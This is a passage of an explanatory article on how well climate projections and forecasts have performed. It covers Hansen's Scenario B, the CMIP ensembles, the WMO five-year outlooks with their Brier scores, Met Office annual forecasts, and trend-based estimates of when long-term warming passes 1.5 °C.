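The test of warming per unit of forcing depends on the estimate of actual forcing, which is uncertain mainly because of aerosols, as Schmidt acknowledges. A different estimate would change how much of Scenario B's error came from its forcing and how much from its response to that forcing. If actual forcing grew 17% more slowly than the central estimate, Scenario B's forcing was 54% too high and its response was exactly right. If actual forcing grew 10% faster than the central estimate, the response was 33% too strong.

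Hansen now argues for slower growth in past forcing, with aerosol cooling still increasing between 1970 and 2005, and for a highly sensitive climate (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026, *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*). The mathematician Nic Lewis (2023) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the historical record. He estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 2.16 °C of warming, with a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C, and reports that only one of the CMIP5 and CMIP6 models he examined has a value below his central estimate. Both views can fit the observed warming if they assume different amounts of aerosol cooling, so the success of the old projections doesn't show which is right.

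The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) argues that Hausfather and colleagues specified their main regression incorrectly, and that a better version helps to reconcile their results with a 2018 study by Lewis and Curry that found models inconsistent with observations. Ordinary standard errors can be unreliable for trending series like these, which is a reason to treat the count of 14 passes with caution. The problem matters less for Scenario B's errors of 54% and 27%, which are simple comparisons of growth rates.

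A second limit is that a projection given as a single line has no probabilities to check. When Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent with observations, the margin they allow comes from uncertainty in the observations, not from any confidence the original modellers stated. The 17 projections therefore provide no evidence about how often outcomes fall within forecast ranges. The 2000 forecast did give a range, but it can be checked against only one or two outcomes.

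The 17 projections are not independent trials, because five come from two papers by Hansen's team and all were judged against the same rise in temperature. Projections for 1970–2000 and 1988–2017 cover mostly different years, so the record offers perhaps two separate tests of multi-decade warming. Checking more variables adds less evidence than it might seem to, because errors in different parts of a forecast are linked, as Allen, Kettleborough and Stainforth point out in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*. They add that a forecast with the wrong warming rate to 2020 will probably still be wrong in 2050, and that "we cannot compute a hit rate with a single verification point".

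They propose judging a forecast by whether it has converged, meaning that better models and finer resolution no longer change it much. Their example is the ratio of warming over the past 50 years to warming over the next 50 under a given scenario, which had stayed similar across generations of models. This test is useful when there is no second climate history to check the forecast against, but models can also converge on a shared mistake. As the changed outlook for the 2000 forecast shows, even a ratio that is stable for a given scenario changes when real aerosols stop following that scenario.

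An accurate global average can also hide regional errors. *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary of a review in *Science Advances*, lists the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean as regions where models often misrepresent long-term trends. Both affect how fast the planet warms, so errors there could cancel over some decades but not others.

### Newer ensembles and the record to 2025

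In a 2025 article, Hausfather repeats the simpler of the two tests for the last three generations of models, using observations up to October 2025. The last row includes only the CMIP6 models whose transient response is within the IPCC's likely range.

| Ensemble and scenario | Observed drivers used up to | Warming since 1970, compared with observations | Observed trends over the last 15–25 years |
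|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, A1B | 2000 | About right | Above the models' 90% range for starting years after about 2002–2004 |
| CMIP5, RCP4.5 | 2005 | About 10% too fast | Above the 90% range for the last 18 years |
| CMIP6, SSP2-4.5 | 2014 | About 23% too fast | Close to the average, recently slightly above it |
| CMIP6 without models outside the range | 2014 | About right | Inside the range |

The comparison since 1970 is the longest but the least independent, because most of those years had already happened when modellers built these ensembles. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that modellers don't always tune their models independently of the past record. The later years are a better out-of-sample test, and CMIP3 and CMIP5 warmed too slowly over them. CMIP6 has matched recent warming better, but it includes the models that warm too fast over the whole period, and its observed drivers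 extend nine years later than CMIP5's.

These comparisons use each scenario's drivers, not the drivers that actually occurred. RealClimate estimates that correcting the CMIP5 drivers changes the ensemble's temperature for 2022 by about 0.1 °C, and that matching the way observers combine air and sea temperatures changes it by about 0.05 °C. Both amounts are small compared with the warming since 1970, but large compared with the disputed gaps between projections and observations over 15-year periods.

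Observed warming over 2011–2025 was about 0.4 °C per decade. Hausfather thinks internal variability probably contributed, because the period starts with a strong La Niña and ends just after an El Niño. The slow warming of 1998–2012 is a reason for caution, because many people at the time thought the models projected too much warming, and much of the gap between models and observations later disappeared as natural fluctuations reversed and scientists corrected biases in ocean measurements. The gap between CMIP5 and observations is now larger than in 2012, with the observations on the warm side.

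If the human-caused rate is about 0.27 °C per decade, the recent trend should fall back and the restricted CMIP6 ensemble will look about right. If warming continues near 0.4 °C per decade, nearly all of these projections will have been too low. Hausfather expects it to take a few more years to tell which is happening.

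## Forecasts of passing 1.5 °C

The Paris Agreement commits governments to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C, but it doesn't define the pre-industrial baseline or the averaging period. Scientists usually judge whether warming has passed the limit by a 20-year average relative to 1850–1900. Many forecasts and news reports instead use a single month, a single year or a five-year mean, and these pass 1.5 °C years before the 20-year average does.

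### Months, years and long-term averages

| Average over | First time above 1.5 °C |
|---|---|
| One month | January 2016 |
| One calendar year | 2024, at about 1.55 °C |
| Four years | 2023–2026, expected |
| Five years | 2023–2027, if 2027 is as warm as forecasters expect |
| Twenty years | Centred on a year between 2026 and 2029, if recent trends continue |

The first and last rows come from Hausfather's *The first month above 2C* (2026), which uses ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with a weather model. Copernicus, the European Union climate-monitoring service that publishes ERA5, also expects the four-year average to pass 1.5 °C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026).

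The same sequence has begun at 2 °C. November 2026 averaged 2.05 °C in ERA5, the first month above 2 °C. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) counts 20 days above 2 °C since 1940, 15 of them in that month. Hausfather puts the long-term trend at 1.48 °C, so November was almost 0.6 °C above it. *Noviembre de 2026 es el primer mes* (Robayna, 2026) cites Hausfather's estimate that a very strong El Niño contributed 0.2 to 0.4 °C of this difference. Datasets have recently differed by up to 0.1 °C, so November may be below 2 °C in some of them.

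A simplified example shows why the probabilities differ. Suppose long-term warming stays at 1.45 °C, and single years vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Averaging over n years divides that standard deviation by √n, which gives 0.045 °C for five years and 0.022 °C for twenty.

| Chance of passing 1.5 °C | Long-term level 1.45 °C | Long-term level 1.55 °C |
|---|---|---|
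| In one given year | 31% | 69% |
| In at least one of five years | 84% | over 99% |
| As a five-year mean | 13% | 87% |
| As a 20-year mean | 1% | 99% |

When the long-term level is just below 1.5 °C, a year above that threshold within five years is likely, but a 20-year mean above it is very unlikely. Averaging moves the probability of exceeding the threshold towards zero if the long-term level is below it and towards one if the level is above it.

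A 20-year average centred on this year includes ten years that haven't happened yet, so observations alone can confirm a crossing only about a decade late. To fill in the missing half, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, combined ten years of observations with ten years of forecasts (WMO, 2025). It estimated warming in 2024 at 1.44 °C, with a 90% range of 1.22 to 1.54 °C. If the upper half of the distribution is roughly normal, there was about a one in six chance that long-term warming had already passed 1.5 °C. Three other central estimates ranged from 1.34 to 1.41 °C, while the filter of Bennedsen and colleagues gave 1.27 °C for 2022.

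### How the five-year outlooks work

Each year since 2020, WMO has published an outlook for the next five years, led by the UK's Met Office. The outlooks use initialised ensembles, which are sets of climate-model runs that start from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. Because of this starting point, the runs' natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, can follow the real ones for a while. Ordinary CMIP runs also contain El Niño events, but their timing is unrelated to that of the real events.

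The method has four main steps:

1. Forecasting centres feed recent observations into their models.
2. They run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The 2025 outlook used 220 runs from 14 institutes.
3. They correct for drift. A model that starts from the real ocean gradually returns to its own preferred climate, which may be too warm or too cold. The centres measure this drift in hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made with the same system, and subtract it separately for each model and each year ahead.
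4. They count the runs that contain at least one year above 1.5 °C. The share of such runs is the published probability.

Centres normally take the runs' future greenhouse gases and aerosols from a middle scenario such as SSP2-4.5 and leave out future volcanic eruptions. The resulting probability is conditional on that path, although WMO presents it simply as the chance of passing 1.5 °C.

The assumed emissions hardly affect a five-year forecast. People emit about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year including land use, or 215 billion in five years. At the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that adds about 0.1 °C. If emissions were 10% higher or lower, the warming would differ by about 0.01 °C, a tenth of the typical variation between years. Aerosols leave the air within weeks, so a sudden change in pollution can have a faster effect, but it would have to be large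 to affect temperature as much as El Niño does.

A large volcanic eruption is the main exception. Pinatubo cooled the world by several tenths of a degree after it erupted in 1991. Suppose an eruption of that size has a 10% chance of happening within five years and would halve the chance of a year above 1.5 °C. A 91% forecast that assumes no eruption would then fall to 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 45.5%, or about 86%. The correction is modest because such eruptions are rare and a year above 1.5 °C may come before the eruption.

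Hindcasts usually include past volcanic eruptions, which forecasters would not have known about in advance. The high skill that WMO reports for hindcasts since 1960 therefore somewhat overstates the skill of real forecasts.

Starting forecasts from observations helps most in the first year or so. The 2025 outlook predicted near-average conditions in the tropical Pacific for the following winter and a 55% chance of above-average temperatures there over the five-year period. It therefore gave almost no warning of the record El Niño of 2026. By May 2026, the models predicted an El Niño for the end of the year.

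### What the baseline does to the probability

The models forecast warming relative to recent decades, and WMO then adds an estimate of how much the world had already warmed. For the 2021 outlook, Hermanson, Smith and colleagues (2022) report in *WMO Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update* a best estimate that 1981–2010 was 0.68 °C warmer than 1850–1900, which gave a 40% chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C in 2021–2025. Estimates from other observational datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 °C, which gave probabilities from 25% to 65%.

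The 2025 outlook relied on an even less certain offset. It added 0.88 °C to convert from the 1991–2020 baseline to a nineteenth-century one, and noted that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99 °C. Yet it published a single probability, 86%, that at least one of the five years would pass 1.5 °C. The 2021 figures imply that the temperature of the warmest of the five years had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 °C across the runs. If the 2025 runs had the same spread, the probability would vary from about 45% to 97% over the range of possible offsets.

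Comparisons with recent years avoid this problem, as Hermanson and colleagues point out, because they don't depend on nineteenth-century temperature measurements. The 2021 outlook also gave a 90% chance that at least one of the next five years would be warmer than 2016, the record year at the time, and an 80% chance that 2021–2025 would be warmer than the previous five years. Both happened.

### The record of the outlooks

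WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) reports a 91% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5 °C and a 75% chance that the five-year mean will. These figures are much closer together than the 84% and 13% in the simplified example because the forecast is centred above 1.5 °C, with individual years between 1.3 and 1.9 °C. If the centre were near 1.6 °C and yearly variation were independent, the five-year mean would be almost certain to exceed 1.5 °C. The chance is only 75% partly because some models run warmer than others in all five years, a difference that averaging over the years does not remove.

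The table lists all seven outlooks. For the 2022 edition, Chronicle India's *WMO's Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update* gives the chance as 50:50. The last column shows the Brier score (lower is better).

| Edition | Period | Chance of a year above 1.5 °C | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020–2024 | 20% | Yes, 2024 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | 2021–2025 | 40% | Yes, 2024 | 0.36 |
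| 2022 | 2022–2026 | 50% | Yes, 2024 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 66% | Yes, 2024 | 0.12 |
| 2024 | 2024–2028 | 80% | Yes, 2024 | 0.04 |
| 2025 | 2025–2029 | 86% | Almost certainly, 2026 | 0.02 |
| 2026 | 2026–2030 | 91% | Almost certainly, 2026 | 0.01 |

The last two outcomes are not yet official, but there is little doubt about them. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) puts January to September at about 1.47 °C, so the last three months must average 1.59 °C for the whole year to reach 1.5 °C. In ERA5, October was 1.75 °C and November 2.05 °C, so the year would fall short only if December were below 1 °C.

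The average score is 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who always answers 50%. This is nearly useless as evidence about the method, because the first five periods all contain 2024, which WMO estimates at 1.55 ± 0.13 °C. If that year had been 1.49 °C, well within the margin, the first two outlooks would have scored 0.04 and 0.16, while 2026 would still have determined the outcome of the other five. The average would then have been 0.09, less than half the actual score.

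The rise from 20% to 91% in six years is more informative. The probability should have increased as long-term warming approached the threshold, and the outlooks forecast a crossing before it happened. But the early probabilities may have been too low. The 2020 edition gave only a 20% chance to an event that happened in the last year of its period.

The five-year means will soon provide a second test. WMO's 2023 edition gave a 32% chance that the 2023–2027 mean would exceed 1.5 °C, and the 2024 edition gave 47% for 2024–2028. *Current Super El Niño could make 2026 a record-breaking year for temperatures* (2026) reports averages across several datasets of 1.43 °C for 2023, 1.52 °C for 2024 and 1.41 °C for 2025. If 2026 is also 1.52 °C, 2027 must exceed 1.62 °C for the 2023–2027 mean to exceed 1.5 °C. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026), an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, forecasts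 about 1.7 °C for 2027, so the mean will probably pass that level.

The outlooks give a 1% chance of a year above 2 °C in 2025–2029 and a less than 1% chance in 2026–2030. With 220 runs, 1% is about two runs, so the small change between editions has little meaning. A record month above 2 °C is consistent with these figures, because an annual average of 1.7 °C in 2027, for example, would still be well below 2 °C. But such a month suggests watching the warmest runs, since a handful of them determine the probability.

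### One-year forecasts

Statistical forecasts for a single year use a few predictors, mainly the long-term trend, the latest temperatures and the state of the tropical Pacific. Global temperature lags the tropical Pacific by around three months, so in December forecasters can predict the start of the next year fairly well, but not its last months, which depend on an El Niño that may not have begun.

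The Met Office issues one of the best-known annual forecasts each December, using statistical methods and its own climate model. Its *2026 outlook* gave a central estimate of 1.46 °C, and Skeptical Science's *Zeke's 2026 and 2027 global temperature forecasts* reports the range as 1.34 to 1.58 °C. The table compares four years of these forecasts with WMO's figures for 2023 and 2024, an average of eight datasets for 2025, and Hausfather's November estimate for 2026.

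| Year | Met Office forecast and range | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.20 °C (1.08–1.32) | 1.45 °C | 0.25 °C too low |
| 2024 | 1.46 °C (1.34–1.58) | 1.55 °C | 0.09 °C too low |
| 2025 | 1.41 °C (1.29–1.53) | 1.44 °C | 0.03 °C too low |
| 2026 | 1.46 °C (1.34–1.58) | about 1.52 °C | about 0.06 °C too low |

The Met Office's forecast for 2023 was much too low. If its range covers at least 90% of the probability, the outcome was more than three standard deviations above the central estimate. Three years of La Niña were ending when the forecast was made, and an El Niño developed during 2023. But Hausfather notes that record warmth arrived well before that El Niño peaked and has been hard to explain fully. Falling aerosol emissions, including those from shipping, may have contributed.

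The forecast for 2024 was easier. By December 2023 the El Niño was near its peak, so forecasters already knew the main reason the following months would be warm. The outcome was within the forecast range, though closer to the top than the middle.

All four forecasts were too low, which would happen one time in sixteen if errors were independent and equally likely in either direction. This is weak evidence that the forecasts underestimate the current trend, and the size of the smaller errors depends on the choice of datasets. Other forecasters expected much the same for 2026. James Hansen predicted about 1.47 °C, relative to 1880–1920 in NASA's dataset.

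### Why the odds for 2026 ranged from 20% to 67%

The chance that 2026 would become the warmest year on record rose abruptly as El Niño strengthened. The Straits Times' *It's likely that 2026 will be the hottest year on record* (2026), which cites the research group Berkeley Earth, reported an increase from 12% in July to 69% in August. Rohde (2026), in *October 2026 Temperature Update*, put the chance at about 97% in Berkeley Earth's dataset. If the July forecast of 12% was well calibrated given what forecasters knew then, it should later reach 97% no more than about one time in eight (0.12 ÷ 0.97).

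Two forecasts published three days apart in early November disagreed about 2026. Hausfather's analysis for Carbon Brief gave it a 67% chance of being warmer than 2024, while Copernicus gave it about a 20% chance of being at least as warm as 2024.

Most of the difference comes from the datasets. Copernicus used ERA5 alone, whereas Hausfather averaged six datasets. His odds for the individual datasets ranged from 97% for Berkeley Earth to less than 20% for ERA5. His ERA5 result is close to Copernicus's forecast, so the statistical methods can explain little of the gap. Copernicus had data through October, while Hausfather relied mainly on data through September, but this also seems to have made little difference.

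| Dataset | Chance that 2026 passes 2024, as Hausfather judged it in early November |
|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | 97% |
| NASA | Record likely |
| HadCRUT5, JRA-3Q and NOAA | Too close to call |
| ERA5 | Under 20% |
| Average of the six | 67% |

The datasets differ because groups fill gaps in the observations differently, and because some measure air temperature over the ocean while others use water temperature. These differences amount to hundredths of a degree, but so did the margin between 2024 and 2026. If the rest of the year could still move the annual average by 0.02 °C (one standard deviation), a 67% chance corresponds to an expected lead of about 0.01 °C, and a 20% chance to an expected deficit of about 0.02 °C. The disagreement of 47 percentage points therefore reflects a difference of less than 0.03 °C.

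Baselines do not explain the gap. Hausfather aligned the six datasets over 1981–2010, then added 0.67 °C to each to express the result relative to 1850–1900. A different offset would shift 2024 and 2026 equally, leaving their order unchanged. It would affect only the chance of passing a fixed threshold such as 1.5 °C. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for that chance, because 2024 was about 1.6 °C in ERA5 and 1.52 °C in the average of the six datasets.

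Both forecasts were reasonable answers to different questions. The 20% was a forecast of what Copernicus would announce in January. The 67% is a better guide to whether the planet was in fact warmer in 2026 than in 2024, because answering that question requires giving weight to all the datasets, each of which measures the same temperature with its own errors.

November's 2.05 °C then raised the chance that 2026 would set a record. It added 0.30 ÷ 12, or 0.025 °C, to the annual average compared with a forecast that November would match October's 1.75 °C. That is slightly more than the deficit implied by the 20% forecast. On 2 December, Hausfather reported that 2026 and 2024 were level so far in ERA5, at around 1.6 °C. The final result was not yet known in early December, and the groups may announce different record years in January. If 2026 finishes first in ERA5, that won't show that Copernicus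 was wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

### Inferring the long-term crossing from hot years

A single hot year does not mean the Paris limit has been passed, but it may help predict when the long-term average will pass it. Reschenhofer (2025), in *The latest monthly highs suggest that the 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold*, summarises two papers published on the same day in February 2025 that used climate-model ensembles to infer this timing from a single hot year.

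Emanuele Bevacqua and two colleagues (2025) found that the first year above a given level of warming usually falls within the first 20-year period whose average reaches that level. If this holds for 1.5 °C, the 20-year period includes 2024, the first year above 1.5 °C. The period would run from 2024 to 2043 at the latest, which puts the crossing at its midpoint, by about 2034.

The result follows from the sizes of the trend and the noise. If the world warms by 0.25 °C per decade, the long-term level is 0.25 °C below the threshold ten years before the crossing. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, a year would then have to be 2.5 standard deviations above the long-term level to pass the threshold, which rarely happens. Ten years after the crossing, a year above the threshold will almost certainly have occurred.

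The argument requires warming to continue. If the rate were 0.1 °C per decade, a year only one standard deviation above the long-term level could pass the threshold ten years early, and the rule would often fail. If emissions fell fast enough for warming to stop at 1.45 °C, hot years would keep passing 1.5 °C but the long-term average never would, as in most of Stat-RCM's simulated futures under SSP1-1.9. A year like 2024 would then be weak evidence of whether warming will exceed the Paris limit.

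Alex Cannon (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from monthly temperatures. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at least 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. In climate-model simulations, such a run usually occurs only after the long-term average has passed 1.5 °C. If the real climate behaves like most of these simulations, the long-term average had already passed 1.5 °C by mid-2024.

WMO's estimate of 1.44 °C for 2024 makes this unlikely, though its range does not exclude it. The models may predict rare runs of hot months poorly, because such runs depend on the strength and length of El Niño events as well as on the trend. Reschenhofer points to a natural precedent from July 1877 to September 1878, when fifteen months in a row were at least 0.24 °C above the average of the preceding 36 months. The corresponding figure for Cannon's twelve months is 0.26 °C. The early measurements are less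 reliable, but they suggest that a short-term rise of this size can occur without a matching rise in the long-term level.

### Extending the trend

Reschenhofer distrusts the reliability of climate models and uses only temperature records. He fits a smooth trend F to the monthly temperatures X by choosing the values of F that minimise

Σ (Xₜ − Fₜ)² + λ Σ [(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) − (Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the slope. The constant λ sets the balance between them, so the trend follows every bend in the record when λ is small and becomes almost a straight line when λ is very large. Economists call this method the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Reschenhofer then extends each trend forward at its average slope over the last five years.

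The forecast date of passing 1.5 °C depends heavily on λ. With data to December 2024, the HadCRUT5 trend passes 1.5 °C in December 2027 if λ is 10 million, in May 2031 if it is 250 million, and not in the near future if it is 2.5 billion. NASA's record, measured from a later baseline, gives November 2027 and October 2031 for the two smaller values. Reschenhofer prefers those values because the trend with the largest λ, the stiffest of the three, fits the latest years poorly.

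He then tests whether these dates fit the heat of 2024. He adds random variation to each trend, with the same month-to-month persistence as the real record, and counts how often the simulated 2024 is as extreme as the real one. With annual data, a crossing in 2030 or 2031 gives a 12–14% chance of a first year above 1.5 °C by 2024, which is only weak evidence against those dates. With monthly data, a crossing in December 2027 gives a less than 5% chance of at least eight months above 1.5 °C in 2024. He concludes that the crossing will probably come before 2028, and could well come before 2027, but has probably not happened yet.

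This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A probability below 5% means that a year as hot as 2024 would be surprising if the trend crossed 1.5 °C in December 2027. It is not the probability that the crossing will happen that late, which also depends on how plausible the earlier dates were beforehand. Reschenhofer also chose to test 2024 after seeing how hot it was, which makes a low probability more likely. He raises this problem himself when discussing Cannon's result.

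Two more years of data give similar dates. Hausfather's curved trend had reached 1.48 °C by November 2026 and was rising by 0.34 °C per decade, compared with 0.28 °C per decade over the past 30 years. The trend would therefore pass 1.5 °C around the middle of 2027, and his full range is 2026 to 2029.

| Evidence used | When long-term warming passes 1.5 °C |
|---|---|
| Bevacqua and colleagues: one year above 1.5 °C, interpreted with ensembles | By about 2034 |
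| Cannon: twelve months above 1.5 °C, interpreted with ensembles | Usually before mid-2024 |
| Reschenhofer: extended trends | 2027–2031 |
| Reschenhofer: simulations around the trends | Probably before 2028, possibly before 2027 |
| Hausfather: recent rates of warming | 2026–2029 |

These dates are consistent with one another, except for Cannon's. The baseline adds more uncertainty than the choice between the trend methods. With warming of 0.03 °C a year, the range of offsets in WMO's 2025 outlook moves the crossing about five years later or four years earlier. Reschenhofer also notes that a 20-year average slightly overestimates the current level when warming accelerates. If the rate of warming rises by 0.1 °C per decade every decade, the average is less than 0.02 °C above the level at its midpoint.

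### The drivers inside a trend

Like the IPCC's 2018 extrapolation to 1.5 °C, these trend-only forecasts need no emissions path but hold only if the drivers keep changing much as before. The fitted slope reflects the combined effect of past greenhouse gases, aerosols and eruptions. Cooling from Pinatubo, for example, slightly lowers the temperatures used to fit the trend, whereas WMO's model runs assume no future eruptions.

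Choosing the smoothing parameter λ involves a judgement about drivers. Temperatures barely rose between 1945 and 1970. Reschenhofer attributes this to a natural oscillation in the Atlantic and therefore thinks a trend should smooth it away. Many climate scientists attribute much of it to growing sulphate pollution. If they are right, a stiff trend removes the effect of a driver as if it were noise. A flexible trend keeps that effect, but neither trend can predict how the next change in aerosols will affect temperatures.

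Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo (2025), in *Global and regional long-term climate forecasts*, describe their forecasts as a "business as usual" scenario in which the explanatory variables are implicit in the trend. They start with 13 statistical models, most of them trends of different shapes, and fit each one to temperatures from 1880 to 2023. For a forecast h years ahead, they relate the temperature in year t + h directly to the information available in year t. They then compare the models' forecasts for past years withheld from fitting, drop the models that others outperform, and average the rest, giving more weight to those that fit well without many parameters.

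The trend models forecast more than 2 °C of warming by 2050 and about 3 °C by 2123. The forecasters call these figures conservative, because models fitted to the whole period since 1880 give little weight to the faster warming of recent decades. They also note that the forecasts are close to projections for a middle scenario such as RCP4.5. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because emissions in that scenario peak around 2040 and then fall by about half, whereas the trend models include no peak and extend the average effect of 140 years in which emissions mostly rose.

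One of their experiments shows how a trend forecast can fail when the hidden drivers change. They fitted models to data up to 1960, before the steepest growth in greenhouse gas emissions, and extended the trends forward. They interpret the rise of actual temperatures above those trends as evidence of the influence of emissions. The same result shows that a careful trend forecast made in 1960 would have been much too low. A trend fitted today could be too high if emissions fell quickly.

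Reschenhofer similarly warns that his forecasts would no longer hold after a structural break, meaning a sudden change in the rate of warming. He adds that such breaks are very rare and recognisable only in retrospect. But analysts can anticipate a change in emissions that a government has planned. A model with emissions as an input can calculate the effect in advance, while a trend model can reflect it only after it appears in the temperature record.

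This limitation hardly matters for the crossing of 1.5 °C, since no plausible emissions cut would change the temperature in 2029 by more than a few hundredths of a degree. It matters much more for 2 °C. Hausfather estimates, by extending recent rates, that the long-term average will pass 2 °C between 2043 and 2047, and he stresses that the date depends on future emissions. Under SSP1-2.6, the IPCC's best estimate of warming at the end of the century is only 1.8 °C, so on that path warming would probably never reach 2 °C.
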